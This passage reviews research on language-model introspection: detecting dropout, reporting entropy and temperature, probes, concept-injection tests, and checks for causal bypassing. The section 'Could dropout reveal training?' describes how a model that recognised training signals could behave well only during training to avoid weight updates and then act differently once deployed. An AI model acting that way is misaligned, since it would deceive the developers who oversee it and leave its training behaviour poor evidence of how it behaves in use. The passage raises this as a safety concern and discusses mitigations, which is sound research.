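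Fornasiere and colleagues are not surprised that the activations contain the information, and they expect that a simple probe could separate dropout from noise. They cannot explain how a model connects the disturbance to the right word, since texts about dropout do not show it what dropout does to its own activations. The experiments rule out several simple explanations but do not identify the mechanism. The researchers have not yet tested whether the models would do better if they could reason in writing first, or whether they can recognise other changes, such as quantization, which stores a network's numbers less precisely.

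### What remains in ordinary use

These results are of little use to someone talking to a deployed chatbot. Dropout is normally off after deployment, so the correct answer is always "no" and gives the user no information. A model that could detect dropout would do no better than one that always answered "no", and might do worse. At the highest false alarm rate in the one-sentence experiment, it would wrongly report a perturbation about one time in eight.

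If an operator left dropout on by mistake, a correct report from the model would be informative. But dropout is a software setting, so the operator can check it directly.

Engineers sometimes turn dropout on deliberately after training, in a method called Monte Carlo dropout. They run the same input several times, each time with a different random mask, so the predictions vary slightly. They treat large variation as a sign of uncertainty, because it means the model's answer depends on which parts of the network happen to be active. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) examines how 19 transformer models behave under this procedure.

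*Distilling What Matters* (2026) uses it to decide what a smaller model should learn from a larger one. The method turns on the larger model's dropout layers, sets the rate for attention to 0.1, runs several passes and then restores the original settings. It works even if the developers released the model with dropout disabled. For each token, it calculates

H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

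where H is entropy. Suppose there are two possible tokens and two passes. If one pass gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average distribution is even, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each separate distribution has an entropy of 0.33, so the difference is about 0.37. If both passes had given 0.5 and 0.5, the difference would be zero. The measure therefore separates disagreement between passes from uncertainty that every pass shares.

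A self-report would add little here. The engineers already know that dropout is on because they turned it on. They want to measure how much the outputs differ between passes, and a model couldn't report that from a single pass, even if it reported dropout accurately, because it has no access to the other passes.

### Developers still using dropout

Many language models never encounter dropout because, as Liu, Bauer and Manning found, their developers train them without it. Some recent models, including Microsoft's large 2026 model, are trained with it.

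Vasylenko and colleagues argue that dropout can help models handle texts longer than those they trained on. They trained a modified version of the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 on a further 1 billion tokens with dropout. It could then find, with perfect accuracy, a piece of information hidden in a text 64 times as long as its training texts. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), using dropout during post-training helped a 135-million-parameter model retain more of its earlier abilities after further fine-tuning.

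Dropout can also remain on during reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, has an option to disable dropout. The option is off by default, so a model whose configuration includes dropout may keep it during this stage. The *TRL documentation* recommends the option for training that compares a model with a reference copy, because dropout can give different probabilities for the same input.

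### Could dropout reveal training?

If developers use dropout in training and turn it off afterwards, recognising dropout gives a model a clue about whether it is being trained. Fornasiere and colleagues consider this a possible safety problem. AI developers already worry about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, and training awareness would be similar. A model could give the answers its developers want during training, which would avoid changes to its weights, and then behave differently once in use. Its good behaviour in training would then be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

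Dropout is unusual among such clues because it does not depend on the text. Developers can rewrite a test to look like an ordinary conversation, but rewriting would not remove a signal in the activations.

The experiments do not show that any model uses dropout in this way, and they do not reproduce the conditions of training. The researchers perturbed one sentence in a prompt that otherwise ran normally. Dropout in training usually affects every token, including those of the answer, so the model would have no undisturbed text to compare with. The final version of Olmo3.1-32B also responded to dropout only from a rate of 0.26, which is above common training rates, although its base version responded from 0.06, which is below them.

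A model trained with dropout might not need a comparison. Its weights would have developed under dropout, so running without it might be the unusual condition. Vasylenko and colleagues found that in a SmolLM3 model fine-tuned with ordinary dropout applied after normalisation, turning dropout on changed the variance of the neurons' inputs by an average of 29% in the first 18 layers and 37% in the last 18. A difference of that size at every token could be a usable signal, though nobody has tested whether a model can report it or act on it.

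It is also unclear whether any of the models in LawZero's experiments had been trained with dropout. An earlier version of the paper covered only the Llama, Olmo and Qwen models. In it, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that, according to the models' technical reports, none had been trained with dropout or Gaussian noise. The later version added other models, including Seed-OSS-36B from the Chinese company ByteDance. Hugging Face's *SeedOss* page lists default dropout rates of 0.1 for this type of model. This makes it harder to assume that all eight models were trained without dropout, although the defaults do not establish what ByteDance did during pretraining.

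If most of the models were trained without dropout, their success shows that the ability to recognise it can develop without exposure during training. Fornasiere and colleagues call whether such exposure would strengthen the ability a key question for future work. The obvious experiment is to train two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without, and compare how well they recognise it.

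The training method also affects how much a model could gain from noticing dropout. In supervised training, dropout disturbs the same pass that produces the predictions and determines the update, so a model could in principle predict differently when dropout is on. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes a reply, and the software then scores it and updates the weights. If dropout is on only during the update, it comes too late to affect the reply.

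Fornasiere and colleagues describe this clue as relatively easy to eliminate in practice, unlike the differences in subject and style that can reveal an evaluation. The simplest solution is to train without dropout. Developers who want its benefits could run some safety tests with dropout on and some with it off, and check whether the model behaves differently. They could also use a version that leaves a weaker trace, such as the one Vasylenko and colleagues designed, which rescales and shifts the remaining values to preserve their mean and variance. It reduced the average change in the variance of the neurons' inputs to 9% in the first 18 layers and 6% in the last 18. They developed it to improve performance on long texts, and have not tested whether it makes dropout harder for a model to recognise.

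## Comparing a model's report with an outside observer's guess

LawZero's researchers applied dropout to one of two identical sentences, so someone who read the prompt could have picked the right one only by chance. Entropy is much easier to estimate from the text, and a second language model could do so for thousands of passages. A correct report of low entropy is therefore weak evidence that the model has any access to its own state.

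To find out how much can be inferred from the text alone, researchers show it to an outside observer, usually another language model, and ask the same question about the first model. If the observer answers just as accurately, the report is not evidence of privileged access. Felix Binder and colleagues used an early form of this comparison to study models' predictions of their own behaviour. For entropy, suppose a model's reports had a correlation of 0.5 with the logged values. If the observer's guesses also reached 0.5, the model could have based its reports on the text alone. If they reached only 0.2, the model had an advantage, though it might just be better at judging text.

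### What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about whether a model's report must be more accurate than an outside observer's guess to count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, do not require this. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They call this definition lightweight because it leaves out privileged access and immediacy (the idea that nothing comes between a mind and its own states), which many philosophers treat as hallmarks of human introspection. Others think people work out their own mental states much as they work out other people's, and Comșa and Shanahan favor this view for language models.

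In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Siyuan Song and colleagues object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person correctly concludes that they have a fever. A causal process links the fever to the report, but the person has only read a thermometer, which anyone in the room could have done.

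Song and colleagues instead define introspection as a process that gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation.

The condition about computation matters for entropy and norms because an observer with a copy of the model can recompute both. Suppose a user asks about the entropy at the end of a 1,000-token conversation, and the question and answer take 50 tokens. The observer has to process all 1,000 tokens. The model already has their keys and values in its cache, so it does about a twentieth of the computation. An accurate report could then count as introspection, even though the observer could get the exact value with more computation. An operator who had saved the logits could compute the entropy with very little computation,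 but the definition doesn't specify whether saved logits are "special knowledge".

Song and colleagues also consider excluding very low-level states, such as the value of one neuron, from what counts as introspection. With that restriction, even a model that reported its activation norms perfectly might not be introspecting.

The definition of strict privileged access from Aoki and colleagues ignores cost and instead limits the observer to the input and output texts.

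Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, put a similar requirement into mathematical form. With t for the text, h for the activations it produces and y for the correct label, the requirement concerns two quantities:

I(t; y) and I(h; y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term should be low, meaning the text gives little information about the label, and the second should be high, meaning the activations give a lot. Taken literally, no quantity in ordinary operation could meet this condition, because the same text always gives the same activations in a given model. The text then completely determines the label, and both terms are at their maximum. The first term therefore has to mean what a limited observer can work out from the text, and Singh and colleagues test it this way in practice. Dropout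 avoids the problem because it is random, so the text doesn't determine it.

Singh and colleagues think introspection in the strong sense requires more than privileged access. They describe it as a second-order process, a computation that represents another of the system's own computations. In one of their examples, an injection increases the norm of an activation vector, and a feature that responds to large norms makes the model more likely to write "my activations were altered". The report might be reliable, but the feature could be a simple detector, like a metal strip that bends as it warms. Singh and colleagues offer no direct test for a second-order process. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking inside the model for computational structure shared by a decision and the report about it.

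The simple detector would be good enough for someone who only wants to know the norm. The dispute about second-order processes matters much less for measurement than for claims that models are aware of themselves.

### Asking a model for its sampling temperature

Comșa and Shanahan applied their definition to two of Google's Gemini models. They first asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. They concluded that the description imitated the way human writers talk about their work.

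They then turned to sampling temperature, which has no human equivalent for a model to imitate. Gemini 1.0 Pro accepts temperatures from 0 to 2, and they used 0.5 as low and 1.5 as high. When they asked the model to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and some replies confused it with body temperature. When they told the model that it did have this setting, it answered correctly in their low-temperature example but not in their high-temperature one.

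The prompt that worked had the model write a short sentence about elephants and then judge its own temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and answered "high".

Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as introspection because the temperature affected the style of the sentence, the model reasoned about the style, and this reasoning produced the answer. They offer the dialogues as illustrations and did not measure accuracy, which they say varied. They also acknowledge that any language model could take over another model's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier turns. To partly address this, they had the model write and judge the sentence in a single reply, but its answer still depends on a sentence that anyone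 can read.

Song and colleagues tested whether the models were judging their temperature or just the style of their text. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, which gave 567 replies per model. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the true setting. Three also answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

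To compare models with outside observers, Song and colleagues used the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, up to 324 from each model. All four models judged whether each sentence was written at a low or high temperature, given the sentence and a description of the prompt. The model that wrote a sentence did no better than chance (50%) and was no more accurate than the other models. Models also had no advantage when they judged their own sentences in a separate conversation.

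The first experiment's result largely explains the second's. Each kind of prompt came with equal numbers of low and high temperatures, so a model that always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one would be right half the time. If the writer and the observer are both guessing, comparing them reveals little about which has better access to the temperature. The conditions also differed, since the observers answered at temperature 0, while the writer gave its answer in the same reply as its sentence, at a temperature of up to 2. This could have hidden a small advantage for the writer. Still, the experiments remove most of the reason to believe that models have access to their temperature in tests like Comșa and Shanahan's.

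### Why temperature is a hard case

A model receives the sampled tokens but not the temperature, so it could infer the temperature only by comparing those tokens with the probabilities it had given them.

In the example with logits (2, 0, 0), the average surprise at T = 1 is 0.67 nats, the same as the entropy. If the sampler draws at T = 2 but the model still measures surprise with its T = 1 probabilities, the average rises to 1.09 nats. At T = 0.5, it falls to 0.31. But each token's surprise is either 0.24 or 2.24 nats at every temperature, so the model would need to average over many tokens to detect a change in temperature.

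A chat model's usual confidence makes the inference harder still. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99.7% and another 0.3%. The entropy is then about 0.02 nats, which was Llama's median on its own replies. At T = 1.5, the sampler would pick the unlikely token about 2% of the time. About a third of 20-token sentences would then contain at least one unlikely token, and the rest would show no sign of the high temperature. Real vocabularies contain many unlikely tokens, so the clues would probably be more frequent than this, but a short factual sentence still contains few.

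The model may have the information it needs to infer its temperature by comparing the latest token's surprise with the entropy of the distribution it came from. G. and Lindsey found traces of both in activations. But an observer can make a similar comparison using its own probabilities, which would often be close to the model's on ordinary text, so even a model that inferred its temperature well might have only a small advantage.

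A model's failure to report its temperature is weak evidence that it would fail on the other quantities. The network computes the logits that determine entropy, and activation norms and dropout are present in its layers, so the model could have direct information about all three without inferring them from the tokens it wrote.

### Labels computed from activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An and colleagues asked about something the network does compute. They took 1,200 short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour and used half to choose directions in the model's activation space. For each of the remaining sentences, they averaged the residual stream vectors of its tokens at one layer into a single vector h̄. They then calculated its position along a direction w:

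a = w · h̄

The label was 1 if *a* was above the median and 0 otherwise. One direction best separated moral from immoral sentences, and the others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them.

The prompt presented the labels as scores of "the activation of your brain", and the model had to predict the next one from labelled examples. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate with more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on high-variance principal components than on low-variance ones. A linear classifier with access to the activations did much better, so the model was not using all the available information. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their activation space.

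But Lindsey pointed out that the meaning of the sentences may have been enough to predict the labels. Ji-An and colleagues do not claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

Singh and colleagues measured how well the labels could be predicted from the text alone. They trained linear classifiers on the vectors that the network looks up for each token before its first layer. These vectors reflect which words a sentence contains, but none of the processing that follows. After training on 100 to 400 labelled sentences, the classifiers predicted labels derived from deeper layers about as well as the models did from examples in the prompt. For some models, the classifiers predicted the label for the first principal component almost perfectly.

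Singh and colleagues then shuffled the moral labels at random before fitting a direction to them. The new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell close to chance. This test used fewer sentences than there were entries in each activation vector, and under that condition a classifier can fit even meaningless labels. They therefore repeated it with more sentences on a Qwen model that accepts very long prompts, and got the same pattern.

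The classifiers show that a model could have succeeded without consulting its activations, but not that the models worked this way. The shuffled labels are a better test of access because the meaning no longer helps. A model with some access might still fail, though, because an arbitrary direction is hard to learn from examples. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that directions with little variation were harder. Singh and colleagues accept that an improved version of the task might still demonstrate privileged access.

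The same problem arises with more complicated labels. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested prompts that contradicted a fact the model had learned. The researchers measured how often they could decode each of the two competing answers from the activations, across layers and generated tokens, then asked the model to predict labels derived from this measurement. Singh and colleagues found that classifiers using only the initial vectors for the names involved matched or beat the model on the same 900 examples. They suspect that the classifiers picked up on something simple, such as how common each name is.

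The original researchers had also injected a representation of the contradicting answer without changing the text, and the model's predictions shifted. An observer who saw only the text could not have matched that shift. Singh and colleagues reply that the injection may only have disturbed an ordinary calculation about the names. In that case, the model's answer would have depended on its activations without being a report about them.

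A stricter design keeps the visible sentence the same. Aoki and colleagues asked four models to repeat one sentence while trying to raise an unexplained score computed from their activations, and found only small effects that varied between models and datasets. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* and found no control in seven and a small effect in three. Both studies tested whether models can control their activations, and a model might be unable to do that even if it could report them.

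### How good the observer has to be

A model's report is harder to beat an observer's guess with when the observer knows more about the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models on the same data about how one of them behaved, and the other model then predicted that behaviour as well as the model itself did. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers. But those other models had no special training on the model they were explaining. The two studies also tested different abilities, so they don't contradict each other directly.

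Reviews of the wider evidence are cautious about privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

For entropy, a demanding observer would be a closely related model that processes the same text and gives its own entropy as the guess. This guess might be very good, because related models often make similar predictions. An observer that had to estimate the entropy from general knowledge would be far easier to beat, and beating it would prove much less.

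### When an observer does just as well

If the observer's guesses are as accurate as the model's reports, the claim of privileged access fails, but the reports may still be accurate and grounded. Researchers can check accuracy against the log. Grounding is still possible because the model and the observer can reach the same answer in different ways. After "The capital of France is", a model might report low entropy because of a signal in its activations, while the observer relies on knowing that the answer is easy. To test for grounding, researchers would have to change the entropy while keeping the text the same. If the report stayed the same, it would not depend on the entropy. Even if the model beat the observer, that would not prove grounding, because the model might simply know more about its own habits.

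A model's report may be useful even if an outside observer could be just as accurate. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could write several answers out of the user's sight, compare them, and report how much they differ. An outside observer could do the same, but the model's report would save the user from having to arrange it.

Song and colleagues reply that a model inferring its state from its own text is no different in practice from an external evaluator, and that the point of introspection would be to do without one. Their experiments also show that such a report goes wrong when the text is misleading, as when a model writes a crazy sentence at temperature 0 and then reports a high temperature. A model might likewise infer low entropy from a fluent, confident paragraph even where its probabilities were widely spread. Another model reading the paragraph could easily make the same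 mistake, so asking it for a second opinion would not help.

Tests with dropout or injected vectors avoid the problem because the text gives no clue, so a model that reliably tells altered from unaltered trials must be using internal information. But Singh and colleagues found that some models also reported an injection when only the prompt had changed, so the models may be responding to anything unusual.

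## Changing the quantity to see whether the report follows

Comparing a model with an outside observer shows whether the model's report could have come from the text, but not whether it depends on the quantity. To test that, a researcher has to change the model's activations, keep the text the same and ask again. If the change raises the entropy of one prediction from 0.2 to 1.5 nats, the entropy the model reports should rise too.

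In most published experiments, researchers ask the model only whether they altered anything, and it answers yes or no rather than giving a number.

### Scoring a yes-or-no report

The hit rate, H, is the share of altered trials in which the model reports a change. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sham trials in which it does the same. A model that always says "yes" has a perfect hit rate, so H means little without F. One standard measure combines them like this:

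d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 0.16 into about −1, 0.5 into 0 and 0.84 into about 1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% therefore has a d′ of about 2, while a model that says "yes" in 84% of both kinds of trial has a d′ of 0.

The model that always says "yes" also scores 0, after a small correction. Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, so researchers commonly count 100 out of 100 as 99.5. Both rates become 0.995, which converts to 2.58, so the difference is 0.

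The other common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered trial scores higher than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting as half. A yes-or-no answer allows only two scores, and the formula reduces to

AUROC = ½ + (H − F)/2

Always saying "yes" gives 0.5, which is guessing. Rates of 84% and 16% give 0.84.

d′ and AUROC can disagree about a model that rarely answers "yes". Suppose it does so in 2.3% of altered trials and 0.13% of sham trials. Its d′ is about 1, the same as for a model with rates of 69% and 31%, but its AUROC is only 0.51, compared with 0.69 for the other model. d′ estimates how well some internal signal separates altered from sham trials, regardless of the model's threshold for "yes". The AUROC of the yes-or-no answer is closer to how well a listener could separate them using that answer alone. With few trials, though, d′ can depend on one or two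 answers, so a large value from a small sample is weak evidence.

### No detection in eight open models

In August 2026 Ferrara published a large test of this kind on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, from seven families. Each trial started from a standard benchmark question on a subject such as arithmetic, general knowledge or programming. He altered one part of the computation, usually the residual stream at layer 16, and asked the model whether its computation had changed and how confident it was. Every altered trial had a matching sham trial with the same question.

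Over more than 78,000 measurements, no model reliably distinguished altered trials from sham ones. The main pooled AUROC was about 0.5007, which means that the hit rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 0.14 percentage points. Failing to find an effect does not normally show that it is absent, so Ferrara also calculated how large an effect could have gone undetected. It would be less than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC above chance, which is too weak for any monitoring system to use.

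That bound comes from 11,216 pairs of trials, but Ferrara ran them on just two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct (version 0.3) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The comparison of all eight has 508 usable pairs, between 10 and 94 per model. Its pooled result is also at chance, but the samples for individual models are too small to rule out a modest ability in any one of them.

Both heavily tested models also had a habitual answer. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen reported no change in every scorable trial, altered or sham. Mistral reported a change in 94.9% of altered trials and 89.5% of sham ones, for an AUROC of 0.527. That difference almost vanished in the larger sample. The null result therefore mostly reflects two models that gave nearly the same answer whether or not their internal states had been altered.

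A further 19,520 measurements on three models extended the test to single attention heads, to features isolated by another interpretability method, and to layers from 8 to 31. Detection stayed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5036. In 967 of 1,184 altered trials, the models answered that they could not name a layer when Ferrara asked where the change was.

Replies broke the required format slightly more often after an alteration (14.4%) than in sham trials (11.1%). Dropping those replies gives the two-model sample a d′ of +0.004, while counting them as failures to report a change gives −0.12. The sign is not meaningful in either case.

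### A signal the answers did not use

A null result could mean that the alteration left nothing to report. Ferrara checked this by training linear probes on activations from the altered layer. On 48 activations held back from training, the probes were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. Probes trained on shuffled labels never did as well in 200 attempts. At two later layers, 20 and 24, the probes made no errors for either model.

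Ferrara concludes that the information exists in the model but is lost before the model puts it into words. The first claim is well supported. But the probes used activations averaged over all the prompt's tokens, including any he had altered directly. They therefore don't show whether the signal failed to reach the position where the model forms its answer, or reached it and went unused.

The null result could also mean that the test couldn't detect a success. To rule this out, Ferrara trained a copy of the Qwen model to report one type of alteration, in which a random vector replaced the activations of the first three tokens at layer 16. Training used 400 random vectors and the test used 100 new ones. The trained copy was right in all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, for a d′ of 5.15, the highest possible with that many trials. The questions and scoring therefore evidently work.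 But this alteration may have been easy to detect, because many models have their largest activations at the first token, and replacing those could cause an unusually noticeable disturbance.

The untrained Qwen model always answered "no change", but its average stated confidence in that answer was 0.858 in sham trials and 0.620 in altered ones. Treating lower confidence as a sign of alteration gives an AUROC of 0.647, so an altered trial would look more suspicious than a sham trial about 65% of the time. This was the largest of eight such results, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it. The result suggests that a graded answer can reveal a difference that a yes-or-no answer hides, but it does not show that the confidence was about the alteration, since a disturbed model might be less confident about anything it was asked.

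### Why dropout gave a different result

The dropout experiments at LawZero seem to contradict this, since most models could pick out a disturbed sentence and several could say whether a single sentence had been disturbed. At least four differences between the two studies could explain the discrepancy.

| Difference | Ferrara | Dropout experiments | Tested as an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5 to 15 billion parameters | 8 to 36 billion | No |
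| Place of the alteration | Usually one site at one layer | Every layer, for one sentence | No |
| Strength | Set without regard to whether the model noticed | Range starts where the model's choices beat chance | No |
| Question | Yes or no | Choice between two sentences; also yes or no | Partly |

Model size cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. In LawZero's test, it chose the disturbed sentence about 80% of the time or more when the disturbance was strong enough, but in Ferrara's it performed at chance. Larger models may do better on Ferrara's test, but no one has run it on them.

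The location of the alteration is a more promising possible explanation. Dropout at every layer disturbs a sentence repeatedly as it passes through the network, and attention can pick up the disturbance at any layer. Only the later layers can pick up a single alteration at layer 16, and they may partly compensate for it.

The strength of the alterations is harder to compare. Ferrara measured how far his alteration moved the next-token distribution, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.234 for Qwen, roughly a quarter to a third of the maximum, and 0.057 for Mistral, so the effect was not small in Qwen, at least. LawZero started its range of strengths at the point where each model began to succeed, so good results within that range partly reflect how the researchers chose it.

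Ferrara's control trials, which used a random vector instead of the targeted alteration, hint that the kind or size of the disturbance matters. GLM-4-9B reported a change in about 5% of sham trials, 7% of targeted trials and 38% of random-vector trials. Comparing the random-vector and sham trials would give an AUROC of about 0.67, which is far from chance. Ferrara takes the pattern as a sign that reports respond to disturbance in general rather than to the particular thing he altered. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with his headline claim that no model could detect whether its computation had changed. The comparison is loose, because these rates do not come from matched pairs, and in this model he matched the random vector to a standard length without matching its effect on the output.

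LawZero's results partly support the idea that the form of the question matters. One Olmo model chose correctly between two sentences but rarely said "yes" when asked about a single sentence. Qwen's result in Ferrara's test looks similar, since it always answered "no" while its confidence shifted. Yet most of LawZero's models also passed the yes-or-no version, so the form of the question can explain only part of the gap. The rest of the prompt may matter too, as it did when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added an explanation of how the signal could travel.

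A researcher could separate these explanations fairly easily by applying Ferrara's alteration to one of two identical sentences, asking the same model both kinds of question, and then adding layers and strength one at a time. Until someone does this, his result is best taken as strong evidence about one type of alteration in two 7-billion-parameter models, and weaker evidence about other alterations and models.

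### Reports that change for the wrong reason

Even if the report changes with the intervention, the change in the quantity may not be what caused it. Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe this problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An intervention can change an internal state and, by a separate route, change what the model says about that state, so that the report is accurate without depending on the state.

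In one of their examples, developers fine-tune a model to take more risks, and it then describes itself as risk-seeking. Training may have given it the preference and, separately, a stored fact about itself. In that case, the model would go on repeating the fact even if the preference disappeared. In another example, a model injected with a vector for "bread" says that it is thinking about bread, perhaps only because the vector makes the word more likely.

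The same thing could easily happen with entropy. Suppose a researcher injects a vector associated with doubt. The vector spreads the model's probabilities over more tokens, which raises the entropy, and it also makes words such as "unsure" and "high" more likely. When asked about its entropy, the model reports that the entropy was high. This answer is correct and changed when the entropy did, but it would have changed even if the researcher had kept the entropy fixed.

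To check for this, the researcher could raise the entropy by the same amount using a vector unrelated to doubt. If the model reports a rise only when the doubt vector is present, the report came from that vector rather than from the change in entropy.

If *Introspection or entropy?* is right, some reports of injected thoughts are also bypasses, in which entropy leads to the report instead of being the quantity reported. The post compares such reports to the output of an old autocomplete program in which someone has raised the weight of the word "bunnies". The program might complete "I am thinking about" with "bunnies", which would be correct in a sense, even though the program had not consulted anything.

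Entropy poses a further difficulty, because a standard transformer finishes computing it too late for the exact value to reach later positions. Suppose a researcher alters only the entropy neurons in the last layer and makes the sampler pick the same token as before. The logged entropy changes, but everything later positions can attend to stays the same, so the model's later report cannot change.

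A fair test therefore has to change a middle-layer state that also affects the final distribution, then check whether the logged entropy and the report change together. A report that depends on such a state isn't a bypass in the harmful sense, because the state is a real estimate of entropy.

### Choosing a safer intervention

Morris and Plunkett know of one general remedy, which is to find an intervention that changes the internal state but could not plausibly produce a correct report except through that state. They thought Lindsey's concept injections met this standard when the question was only whether an injection had occurred. A vector for text in capital letters, for instance, has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. They considered it much less informative when the model named the concept, because the vector could supply the name directly.

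They later added a note that even the yes-or-no part might be vulnerable. An injected concept could make the model more likely to mention that concept, and answering "yes, I detect a thought" gives it a chance to do so. Lindsey then tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so that answering "no" gave it the same chance. The results were similar. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, since nobody knows exactly what a concept vector contains.

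Dropout and Gaussian noise are safer in this respect, because they carry no concept that could leak into the reply. Multiplying an activation by a constant to change its norm is also safer. Entropy is the hardest of the three to test this way, because almost anything that alters a model's uncertainty also alters what it is likely to say.

The prompt can also affect a model's report. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) reverses the usual test by keeping the named intervention the same and changing the examples around the question. Three open models had to predict how they would respond if a researcher steered them towards joy, anger, fear or calm. When the prompt included sample answers from the wrong emotion, their predictions moved towards those samples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shift was nearly 14% of the distance between the right answers and the wrong ones. The shift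 fell to about zero in all three models when the prompt made them identify correctly where the samples came from.

No vector was active while these models answered, so they had no altered state to report, and their reliance on the examples is not very surprising. But sample answers could influence numerical reports in the same way. If a prompt about entropy includes a sample answer of "0.3 nats", researchers should also try it with "2.5 nats". If the model's answer changes with the sample, the model isn't reporting its entropy.

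### Ratings that anything can move

A numerical rating can show whether a report rises and falls with a quantity, which a yes-or-no answer cannot. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct hold 40 conversations of ten turns each about everyday topics, with another model playing the user. At every turn, Martorell used a separate question to ask Llama how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, from 0 to 9. For comparison, Martorell found a direction in Llama's activations for each state, for example by contrasting cheerful replies with sad ones, and measured how far the activations lay along it just before the question.

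The ratings the model wrote down were nearly useless. On average it used between 1.1 and 3.9 different numbers, depending on the state. Martorell therefore ignored the written digit and averaged all ten digits, weighted by the probability P(i) that the model gave to each digit i:

rating = Σ i · P(i)

If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, it will normally write "7", but the probability-weighted rating is 7.4. Correlations between these weighted ratings and the measured states ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. Steering the activations along a state's direction also moved the rating for that state as expected. Across the full range of steering strengths, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus moved by about 1.5 to 3.2 points, and impulsivity by less. This version of the paper concluded that the ratings depend causally on the states and are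 a workable way to track them.

The latest version, titled *Don't Ask*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Steering still changes the ratings, but the effect is not specific to the state named in the question. The ratings also fail to track the state before the question, which is the one an observer would want to know about. The paper now warns against relying on them.

Both sets of results can be true. Everything a model writes depends on its activations, so we should expect steering them to change the number it reports. Steering towards happiness while asking for a happiness rating is also very vulnerable to a bypass, because the happiness vector may make high numbers more likely whatever the question is about. To show that a rating measures a particular quantity, a researcher has to show that changing other quantities does not affect it.

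The three quantities allow a clean version of that check. A researcher could increase the norms of some activations in cases where the entropy hardly changes, then ask the model about both. The reported norms should rise and the reported entropy should stay about the same. Raising the entropy while keeping the norms about the same should have the reverse effect. If both answers changed each time, the model would be reporting at most that something was different. No published experiment appears to have done this.

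### A strange prompt mistaken for an injection

Singh and colleagues also tested specificity by adding a "gaslight" condition to the concept-injection test. In this condition they changed only the prompt and left the activations alone. Sentences at the start of the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, such as sushi or democracy, and had to bring it into every reply. The model then had to say whether a researcher had injected a thought. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of trials in which they reported an injection.

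| Model | No change | Injected vector | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after a strange prompt as after a real injection. Without the last column, it would appear to detect some injections and raise no false alarms. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, the two models that best reproduced Lindsey's original pattern, also falsely reported injections after gaslight prompts.

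The models had only two answers to choose from in the first test, and "you put a thought in my mind" is a reasonable reply to a prompt that orders a model to think about sushi. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a second test with "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B answered "injection" for 40.2% of real injections and "prompt manipulation" for 37.6%. With another wording, it was close to chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to irregularity in general.

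The figures for the first wording are a little better than that conclusion implies. The same model answered "injection" after only 17.3% of gaslight prompts and 11.7% of unchanged ones, so its answer did carry some information about where the oddity came from. But the information was poor, results varied widely between concepts, and the researchers had already selected the layer and strength at which the model did best.

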